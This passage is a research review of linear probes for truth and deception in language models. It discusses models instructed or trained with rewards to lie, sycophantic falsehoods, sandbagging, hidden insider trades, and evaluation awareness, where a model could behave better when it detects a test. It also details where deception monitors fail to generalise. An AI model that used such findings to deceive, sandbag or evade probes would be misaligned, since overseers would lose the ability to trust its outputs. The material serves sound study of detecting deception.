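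Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used this reasoning to define four error scores. They trained probes using logistic regression, difference in means, and Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method. They also built a more stable variant of the unsupervised method. They tested the probes on LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, and on OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. Let $p(h)$ be the probability a probe assigns to a hypothesis on its own, $p(h;q^+)$ the probability after a text that affirms a relevant premise, and $p(h;q^-)$ the probability after a text that denies it. Every score is relative to the premise effect, $PE = p(h;q^+) - p(h)$.

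| Score | Definition | A high value means that |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | $\lvert p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ | a premise of random letters, $\tilde q$, moves the probe |
| E2 | $\lvert p(h;q') - p(h)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ | an unrelated premise, $q'$, moves the probe |
| E3 | $\max\{(p(h;q^-) - p(h))/PE,\ 0\}$ | denying the premise works like affirming it |
| E4 | $\lvert p(h;q^-) - p(h;q^+)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ | it matters whether the text affirms or denies the premise |

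E3 measures errors for a reader who trusts the text, and E4 measures errors for a reader who relies on prior knowledge. No probe that responds to premises can avoid both kinds of error, so only E1 and E2 should always be low.

One logistic probe, from layer 14 of the smaller LLaMA-2, was trained on school science questions without premises. It was 92% accurate when the text affirmed relevant premises, but random letters shifted its output 89% as far as a real premise did, and unrelated premises 85% as far. A probe trained only on isolated sentences therefore reacts to the mere presence of earlier text. Training with premises in the text reduced the shift to 43% for random letters and 56% for unrelated premises.

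The same probe's results fell between those of the two readers. Answers that followed from the premises had an average probability of 0.75 when the text affirmed the premises and 0.61 when it denied them. For answers that contradicted the premises, the averages were 0.25 and 0.39. Denying the premises moved both averages closer to 0.5 but did not reverse their order.

Neither reader could justify some of the results on another dataset, whose premises and hypotheses described a picture the model could not see. At layer 13, a logistic probe trained without premises gave hypotheses that followed from the premise an average score of 0.67 when the text called the premise correct, but 0.75 when it called the premise incorrect. At layer 20, the average was higher when the premise was called correct, as it should be (0.65 versus 0.57). Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe had partly learned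 which hypotheses tend to be true in this dataset whatever the picture shows.

On the science questions, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe beat chance without also responding to the premises, so no layer appeared to store the model's own view unaffected by the prompt. The later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo were also more sensitive than those of the base model to whether the text affirmed or denied the premise, which fits with training a model to accept what users tell it. The larger LLaMA-2 did not have consistently lower error scores. The errors could come from the probes, or the models themselves may be influenced by irrelevant text. Several probing methods had the same problem, so a flaw in one method would not fully explain the errors.

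In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage, and took the activation just before the response. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the one for the true response, then measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage. The two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge rotated the vectors more than passages that agreed with it. Relevant passages generally changed the vectors' angle or length more than random or irrelevant text did.

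The measurement doesn't depend on which response is true, so it doesn't show that the truth direction is most stable in the middle layers. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors but leave the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. The results therefore describe the difference between being about to support a statement and being about to refute it. That difference may be related to truth, but it is at least as closely related to the model's next answer.

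### Instructions to lie

An instruction to lie separates a statement's truth from the model's answer, because the model is now supposed to give the incorrect answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False" under a prompt that asked for honesty, a neutral prompt, or a prompt that asked for deception and incorrect answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled about 97% of plain statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Not every model complied. Mistral 7B was still right 92% of the time when told to lie.

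Long and colleagues then trained probes on the Llama model and on Gemma-2-9B to predict the True or False output that each prompt called for. At layer 16 of the Llama model, a probe designed to allow for negation was 83% accurate under the honest prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. At layer 21 of the Gemma model, the same kind of probe was between 82% and 85% accurate under all three prompts.

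Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the facts in its middle layers and switches to the false answer later, but their probes do not establish this. Under the deceptive prompt, the required output is "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one. A probe trained on these labels can succeed by reading the truth and reversing the sign, or by reading an answer that the model has already reversed. It would be more informative to train a probe under the honest prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one, as Mallen and colleagues did when they moved probes from Alice's contexts to Bob's. Long and colleagues instead trained a separate probe for each prompt. They also describe a single boundary that predicts the required output under all three prompts, but such a boundary would be tracking the answer, since its ranking of true and false statements would have to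 reverse when the model lied.

They used sparse autoencoders for a more detailed comparison, averaging each feature's activity over the whole dataset under each prompt. In the Llama model, the averages under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under the honest and neutral prompts stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In the Gemma model, the divergence came mostly after layer 16. A few features were active almost only under one kind of instruction.

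This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the instruction, but weak evidence that the truth direction changed, because each average combines true and false statements. A feature could be active only for true statements under the honest prompt and only for false ones under the deceptive prompt. Its relation to truth would be reversed, but in a balanced dataset its average would be the same under both prompts. Conversely, a feature that responds to the word "dishonest" would shift the averages a lot without any change in how the model represents truth.

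Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals comes closer to the informative experiment. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with a low AUROC for the true bit has a high AUROC for the required answer. Each conversation used its own random code for writing 0 and 1 as letters, so that a probe could not succeed by reading the output letter.

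Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on ally conversations averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the truth there, and the ally-trained probes had found a direction that matched the required answer. At earlier layers, ally-trained probes also reached 1.000. Mallen and colleagues' middle-layer probes similarly tracked the facts in most cases.

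The mixed training set was about twice as large, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. The prompt also stated the bit, so the successful probe may have read a retained copy of the input. When an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 only in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. But that version lied to rivals only part of the time, and Jayabahu's attempts to train a reliable liar on the inferred bit failed. Training a probe on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which the developer of a monitor may not have.

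### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Neither Poulis and colleagues nor Long and colleagues changed any activations, so their results cannot show whether the models use the information that the probes read.

In the larger LLaMA-2, Schouten and colleagues took premises that the text affirmed and moved their activations in layers 8 to 14 towards "false" along the probe's direction. The probe's probability fell by up to about ten percentage points for later hypotheses that followed from those premises, and rose for hypotheses that contradicted them. Logistic regression gave a smaller effect than the other methods. So the position of one sentence along the direction causally affects the position of the next. But they measured the outcome with the same probe, so it is unclear whether the model's own answers would have changed.

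In the Gemma model that lied to every rival, Jayabahu found that adding the direction from the mixed training set made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. In the instructed version, Jayabahu steered at layer 32 and measured the share of answers to rivals that were truthful when the bit was 1. Across the strengths tested, this share ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed direction and from 16% to 93% with the direction from ally conversations. The mixed direction was therefore worse for changing behaviour, although it was better for reading the truth. Even the larger effect may not involve truth, because each steering strength pushed every conversation the same way, and a general bias towards answering "1" would also make more of these answers truthful.

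## Truth probes moved between tasks and kinds of lying

Moving a probe to a new task is a harder test than changing the words around a fixed statement, because the topic, the format and sometimes the meaning of "false" change too. Researchers usually train one probe on each dataset, test every probe on every dataset, and report the AUROCs in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal cells show how well each probe classifies new examples from its own training dataset, and the off-diagonal cells show how well it transfers to the others.

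An off-diagonal cell near 0.5 means no transfer, and one well below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. If a whole column is low, including its diagonal cell, the dataset is hard for any linear probe, so the low scores are weak evidence about directions. High scores can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) trained deception probes on lies about one kind of fact at a time and tested each probe on the other two kinds, and all six off-diagonal cells were 1.000. But the lies in all three datasets followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned the template.

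### Two opposite conclusions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared probes across seven question-answering tasks. They had a model answer the questions and a language model judge each answer, then trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct from the activation at its end. Their main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but probes for biology questions and maths problems transferred poorly. They concluded that models have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

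The geometric evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. Azizian and colleagues call two directions nearly orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which only means they are more than 60 degrees apart. Random directions in a space this large are almost exactly perpendicular, so a pair with a similarity of 0.3 would still be clearly related. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only a few coordinates of the activation, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates. But when several coordinates carry the same signal, a sparse probe tends to rely on one of them somewhat arbitrarily, so two probes can detect the same signal using different coordinates.

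Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Their first test was whether probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
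| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

They infer that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, but their choice of layer could also explain part of the result. They probed Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, where Poulis and colleagues found that the direction that reverses under negation is still strong. Some of the probes that failed might have worked at a later layer.

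On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics. They transferred to trivia and exam questions too, and on the exam questions they ranked answers better than probes trained on exam questions did. Putting worked examples before the question helped, and errors in some of those examples made almost no difference.

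Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for success. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, while Azizian and colleagues compare each probe with one trained on the target task. An AUROC of 0.65 could therefore be a success in one paper and a failure in the other. A practical test by Bao and colleagues shows the size of the effect more clearly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of trivia questions correctly. The probe accepted 80.3% of the model's answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. If the scores were Gaussian with equal variance, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78. The probe's ranking is useful, but its threshold is far too lenient for this task.

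The two papers also address somewhat different questions. When a model answers a maths problem wrongly, its activations may not represent the answer as false, which leaves a probe for falsehood nothing to detect. A probe for correct answers may then rely on signs of confidence or difficulty, which could easily differ between arithmetic and trivia.

Liu and colleagues had already found that probes trained on a single dataset transferred poorly, while probes trained on more than 40 transferred fairly well. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Adding examples from the test datasets to the training data still raised the logistic probe's accuracy from 69% to 79%, so transfer from the other datasets was incomplete. Part of that gain may come from the probe learning to recognise GPT-4's style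 rather than truth, because GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides can be right. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis says that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for every kind of truth, some for several kinds and some for only one. A probe trained on a single dataset learns a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers depends on which ones are in the mixture.

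To test this, they built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the statements except the ethical ones, and the researchers presented each statement as the probed model's reply to a request for a fact. Their main experiments used logistic probes on activations from layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the reply.

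They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and maths questions to find out its normal answers. They then asked again, with an introduction from a user who claimed to be an expert and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question and the same introduction, except that the user stated the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

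For the other kind, they put true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." They labelled the true statements as lies, because the user now expects falsehoods. They call this dataset expectation-inverted.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another. The definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

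The AUROC of 0.28 is easier to understand if we label statements by their content. The expectation-inverted probe learned to score false statements as honest, so reversing its sign gives a probe for literal truth, with an AUROC of about 0.72 on ordinary statements. Part of what the probe found under the dishonest prompt therefore still tracked truth without that prompt. Ordinary truth probes transferred less well to the dishonest prompt. Labeling by content changes their AUROC from 0.55 to 0.45, so they tracked neither the facts nor the user's expectations there. The angle between two directions can't explain this asymmetry, because it doesn't depend on their order.

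The joint probe does not measure literal truth, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in the ordinary datasets but below false ones after the dishonest prompt. A prompt that only added an offset would leave the ranking unchanged. The probe must therefore use something that combines truth with context, such as whether a statement fits the request, unless it uses a reversed truth direction specific to the topics of the expectation-inverted statements, which come from a different collection. In either case, it would be the wrong choice for a monitor meant to flag every falsehood.

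A different objection to the sycophancy labels is that they may count sincere answers as lies. A Stanford physics professor's preference for answer D is some evidence that D is correct. If that evidence persuaded the model, its reply is not a lie, and a truth probe would be right not to flag it. Llama 3.3 70B switched to the preferred answer on 8.5% of questions, and did so more often when it had been less confident, which fits persuasion as well as flattery. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the questions that the model had originally answered correctly, but this does not rule out persuasion, because a model can also be persuaded that a correct answer is wrong.

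### What failed transfer and joint training can show

Two domains can share a truth direction even if a probe fails to transfer between them, and they can lack a shared direction even if a joint probe succeeds on both. A small example shows why. Suppose that activations have two dimensions, that each class has variance 1 in every dimension, and that the average false statement is always the exact opposite of the average true one. Each probe is a difference in means.

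| | Domains share a truth feature | Domains share nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average true statement in domain A | (1, 2) | (1.5, 0) |
| Average true statement in domain B | (1, −2) | (0, 1.5) |
| AUROC of A's probe on A | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of A's probe on B | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| AUROC of joint probe on A and on B | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On the left, the first coordinate indicates truth in both domains, but A's probe relies mostly on the second coordinate, which reverses in B. The probe therefore transfers very poorly even though a shared direction exists. On the right, the domains share no truth direction. The joint probe adds their two separate directions, which works because they don't interfere much with each other. The joint probe scores almost the same in both cases.

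A third domain can distinguish the left case from the right. Suppose the average true statement in domain C is (1, 0, 2) on the left, where the shared feature is still present, and (0, 0, 1.5) on the right. The joint probe, with no training on C, scores 0.92 on the left and 0.5 on the right.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows that real probes can fail in the way the left column describes. Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.71 on reports that hide an insider trade and 0.61 on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They then described the activations by 100 principal components, the main directions of variation in the role-playing data, and searched for a small set of components that transferred well, still fitting the probe's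 weights only to role-playing data. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets.

The search used labelled examples from the target datasets to choose the components, so it shows that a transferable direction existed but not that anyone could have found it in advance. A stricter version used no target data. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the role-playing examples at its two extremes and rate how well the contrast would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.88 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging. (*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* explores coordinates based on personas instead.)

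The results of Azizian and colleagues look more like the right column. A probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes, so a single direction worked for every task. But it did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh. Neither the best possible weighted combination of the six other directions nor a nonlinear probe closed that gap.

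Poor transfer also made it hard to set a safe threshold. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% of them on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious calibration method they tried reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

The evidence from Ying and colleagues is mixed. Their five kinds of truth clearly share something, because probes transferred between them without joint training. The joint probe's high scores on the two kinds of lying don't show that these also share something, because it was trained on examples of both. Its scores on insider trading, sandbagging and role-played deception are more informative if it was not trained on those, as the paper's list of training data suggests. Ying and colleagues warn that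 new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

### General and specific directions

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that the covariance-weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They derived the near-linear relationship between the weighted cosine and transfer AUROC from Gaussian assumptions and tested it on three models and 24 datasets, including some about gender and general language tasks. The weighted cosine's $R^2$ was above 0.93 in every condition, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.06. The relationship was weaker for difference-in-means probes, with an $R^2$ of 0.79.

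The weighted cosine explains transfer but can't predict it for a new kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain. Anyone who has those examples can measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues used a procedure that repeatedly erases what a probe has found. They trained a probe on all domains, took its direction $v$ (scaled to length 1), and removed that direction from every activation:

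$$h \leftarrow h - (v^\top h)\,v.$$

They then trained another probe on what was left and repeated the process. This gave five perpendicular directions that worked across all domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After also removing directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on each domain separately. Most of the resulting directions still worked well on their own domain but were near chance on the others.

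The procedure shows that activations contain domain-specific information about the labels, but not that this information is about truth. Gemini wrote most of the statements, so a direction that works for only one dataset might reflect how Gemini phrased its false claims.

In a related experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect truth in one domain, then retrained probes on the other domains. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own domains, but transferred to some domains and failed on others. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared information came from groups of three to six domains, and little came from directions common to all domains or unique to one. The fitting method was designed to favour simple explanations, so the exact groups are less certain than the overall pattern of partial overlap.

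Steering provides some evidence about which directions the model uses. Ying and colleagues added each direction at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to a factual question to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%. The specific directions helped most when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so they reinforced its knowledge rather than correcting its mistakes.

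One explanation is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, as in the right column of the example, and that the model uses only the specific ones. But all the test questions were factual, which favoured directions learned from factual statements. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A fairer comparison would also steer the model on sycophancy and the other domains. Jayabahu's results also fit the explanation, however, because the direction trained on both allies and rivals was good for reading the secret bit but poor for changing the answer.

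### Sycophancy and chat training

Chat models are made by training base models, which have learned only to predict text, to act as assistants. Ying and colleagues tested whether this further training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods. Probes trained on four kinds of truth (all but the ethical one) scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly, which keeps their weights small, so the gap in those models depends partly on how the probe is fitted.

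Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Pandey (2026) reports in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that further training to discourage sycophancy cut Mistral 7B's sycophancy rate from 28% to 2%, but a sycophancy probe's AUROC on plain false statements only fell from 0.844 to 0.836. This is a reason to doubt the explanation, because behaviour can change a great deal with transfer between the two kinds of falsehood barely changing.

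Pandey also found much better transfer from sycophancy to ordinary falsehood, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on three models but only 0.61 on a fourth. Pandey's explanation is that probes trained on full activations pick up details of the task along with the shared signal. But an appendix describes the probes behind these scores as ordinary logistic regressions on residual-stream activations, so they should have had the same problem.

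The choice of examples may explain more. Pandey trained the probe to detect whether a user's stated belief was wrong, using the activation from before the model replied. The training data included cases where the model then corrected the user. Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model gave in, and its internal signal that the user was wrong may have been weakest in those cases.

Pandey also compared attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In 12 models, a median of 67% of the heads that mattered most for sycophancy also mattered most for factual falsehood. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but left its accuracy at judging facts almost unchanged. Tasks that share heads can still use different directions. Across six models, the average cosine between the top heads' outputs for the two tasks ranged from 0.43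 to 0.81. When the user stated an opinion with no right answer, many of the same heads were involved, but the resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with a cosine below 0.14 in magnitude.

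## How the wording used to extract a direction shapes it

A direction depends on both the prompts researchers extract it from and the prompts they apply it to. To extract a direction for a concept such as deception, researchers often compare a model's activations on a prompt that brings up the concept with its activations on a contrasting prompt that doesn't. Different pairs of prompts for the same concept can produce quite different directions. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between steering vectors made from the same datasets with different types of prompt.

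### Thirty-six directions for one concept

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). It matters for safety because a model that detects a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Researchers often measure it by finding a direction, the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that suggest an evaluation and on prompts that suggest deployment. They then check how well this direction separates new prompts of the two kinds, and treat the result as a score for the model.

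Published results differ on whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that the awareness score rose with size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such pattern in 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest.

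Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested whether wording alone could produce either trend. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, paired them in all 36 ways, and placed the same task text inside each framing. This gave each model 36 directions for what was supposed to be one concept, and only the framings could explain the differences between them.

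Noël scored each direction on 400 prompts from an existing dataset, half test questions and half real user requests. The score was the largest $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ at any layer, so a direction that ranked the prompts backwards could score as high as one that ranked them correctly. The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the 36 combinations. All three use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial with human supervisors watching the transcript.

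| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would have concluded that awareness grows with size from the first deployment framing alone, but the opposite from the third alone. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

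Four models are very few for a correlation, so the trends could be noise. To check, Noël split the test prompts in half and calculated each framing's trend on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts. The trends therefore depend far more on the framing than on which test prompts were used. The same design also produced both positive and negative trends in two other model families, though most were positive (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2).

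Noël concludes that differences in wording caused the published disagreement. The experiment shows that wording could cause such a disagreement, but it may not have caused this one, because Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek both followed an earlier method and appear to have used the same 203 contrastive questions. They tested different models, which may explain more of the difference than wording does.

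The directions also differed between pairs of framings. Directions calculated from the same pair of framings but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995. For different pairs of framings, the average was 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. This comparison covered ten models from four families, so it rests on more evidence than the trends with size.

The average cosine of 0.375 includes pairs of directions that share either an evaluation framing or a deployment framing. Noël attributes about 27% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all of them, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. If the directions have similar lengths, these shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between directions with no framing in common, 0.59 between those with the same deployment framing, and 0.67 between those with the same evaluation framing. Averaging over all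 pairs gives the measured 0.375. The common component therefore makes up only about a quarter of a typical direction's squared length.

The near-perfect agreement across tasks is weak evidence that evaluation awareness is stable. Each task appears on both sides of the subtraction, so most task-specific content probably cancels, leaving the difference between the two framings. A single task recovered almost the whole direction, with a cosine of 0.9925. A single one of Manek's questions, whose wording varies from item to item, gave a cosine of only 0.138.

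### How much of the score belongs to the model

Generalizability theory can quantify this problem. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for measurements that depend on choices made by the person measuring. It splits the variance in scores among its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for instance, splits it among students, writing tasks, raters and the interactions between them. A rater who is equally strict with everyone does not affect the ranking of students. But if raters disagree about which students are better, an interaction between student and rater, the ranking depends on who did the marking.

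In Noël's study, the models take the place of the students, and the framings and test prompts take the place of the raters and tasks. The reliability of a ranking of models based on $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of test prompts is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mf}^2/k + \sigma_{mi}^2/n + \sigma_{res}^2/(kn)}.$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance due to real differences between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ is the interaction between model and framing, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is the interaction between model and test prompts, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means that a new set of framings and prompts would rank the models the same way. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.8.

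For the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores, and the reliability with a single framing was 0.018. Adding test prompts without limit would raise reliability only to 0.021, because the variance from the interaction between model and framing is about 47 times the variance between models ($1/48 \approx 0.021$). Adding framings without limit would raise it to 0.541. The top-scoring model also changed with the framing. The smallest model scored highest under 11 of the 36 framings and the largest under 14, while random rankings would give each about nine.

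The number of framings a sound comparison needs depends on how much the models really differ. With the small differences Noël measured, no number of framings would reach a reliability of 0.8. If the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine would be enough. The OLMo-2 models needed ten, based on their own measured differences. But these figures treat the framings as interchangeable. Treating the evaluation and deployment wordings as separate sources of variance gives a requirement of 56 evaluation framings. Noël recommends publishing the score for every framing instead of an average, because the spread is the main result.

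Unstated details of the calculation also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the published method, which differed, for example, in which layers they included and whether they counted blank tokens. When the analysis included the choice of version as another source of variance, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, a change in newline characters reversed the sign of a main result.

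The 0.8% figure may not hold for other models. Reliability is low when an instrument is poor or when the things it measures are nearly alike, and these four models may differ little in evaluation awareness. Among the OLMo-2 models, the share was 13.1%. Any estimate from so few models is very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety benchmarks with five models and found a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

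A more serious objection is that Noël may have created the variance by writing unusually diverse framings. Noël replies that both published correlations fall within the range of the 36 framings, so the set covers current practice. This reply is weak, since a range from −0.99 to +0.94 would contain almost any correlation. Noël does acknowledge that the framings are a designed set and that the size of their effect depends on that design.

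The framings may also not all express the same concept. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats differences between prompt variants as measurement error only if the variants express the same concept. Noël's deployment framings differ in more than wording. An agent halfway through a job is in a different situation from a chatbot in a private conversation, and a model could reasonably represent the two differently. Some of the measured "error" may therefore be real differences in meaning. Framings collected from many independent researchers would give a better estimate of how much ordinary choices of wording matter. Even so, a researcher who uses only one framing cannot tell how much of the score comes from that choice.

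### What a meaningless direction scores

A flaw in the test prompts affects all these scores. The evaluation examples are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the deployment examples are requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choices" for one class and "write" for the other. Any direction related to prompt format can therefore score well without representing evaluation.

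To find out how well, Noël built directions with no consistent meaning. Manek's contrastive questions each come with two opposite answers, which give a pair of activations, $a_i$ and $b_i$. The real direction is the average of the differences $a_i - b_i$. The control gives each difference a random sign:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1.$$

This keeps the questions, the activations and the scoring method but removes the consistent contrast between the answers. Noël repeated it 200 times for four Qwen2.5 models, each with two prompt formats.

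On average, these meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7B model, Manek's score was 0.190, while the control averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. One model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the control with the first format. Two other models met this threshold with the second format, but no model met it with both.

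It may seem strange that a random direction can separate anything. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $\Sigma$ their covariance and $D$ the number of dimensions. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared gap between the classes averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/D$, and the variance within them averages $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/D$. The squared separation is therefore about

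$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

in which the number of dimensions cancels. If two classes differ in many respects at once, as multiple-choice questions and user requests do, this ratio is large enough to matter. It predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël measured 0.599. Taking the best of several dozen layers then raises the score further.

This flaw also means that Noël's trends with model size may reflect formatting more than awareness. A framing might score well on a particular model because its direction happens to overlap with the multiple-choice format. The flaw does not affect the cosines between directions, since calculating them does not involve the test prompts.

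Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a similar problem in trained probes. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained to separate benchmark questions from user requests labelled 94.5% of user requests as evaluations after a language model had rewritten them in a benchmark format. When Devbunova included both formats in both classes during training, the error fell to 7.2%. But all the user requests, and none of the benchmark questions, came from one collection of user chats, so the second probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

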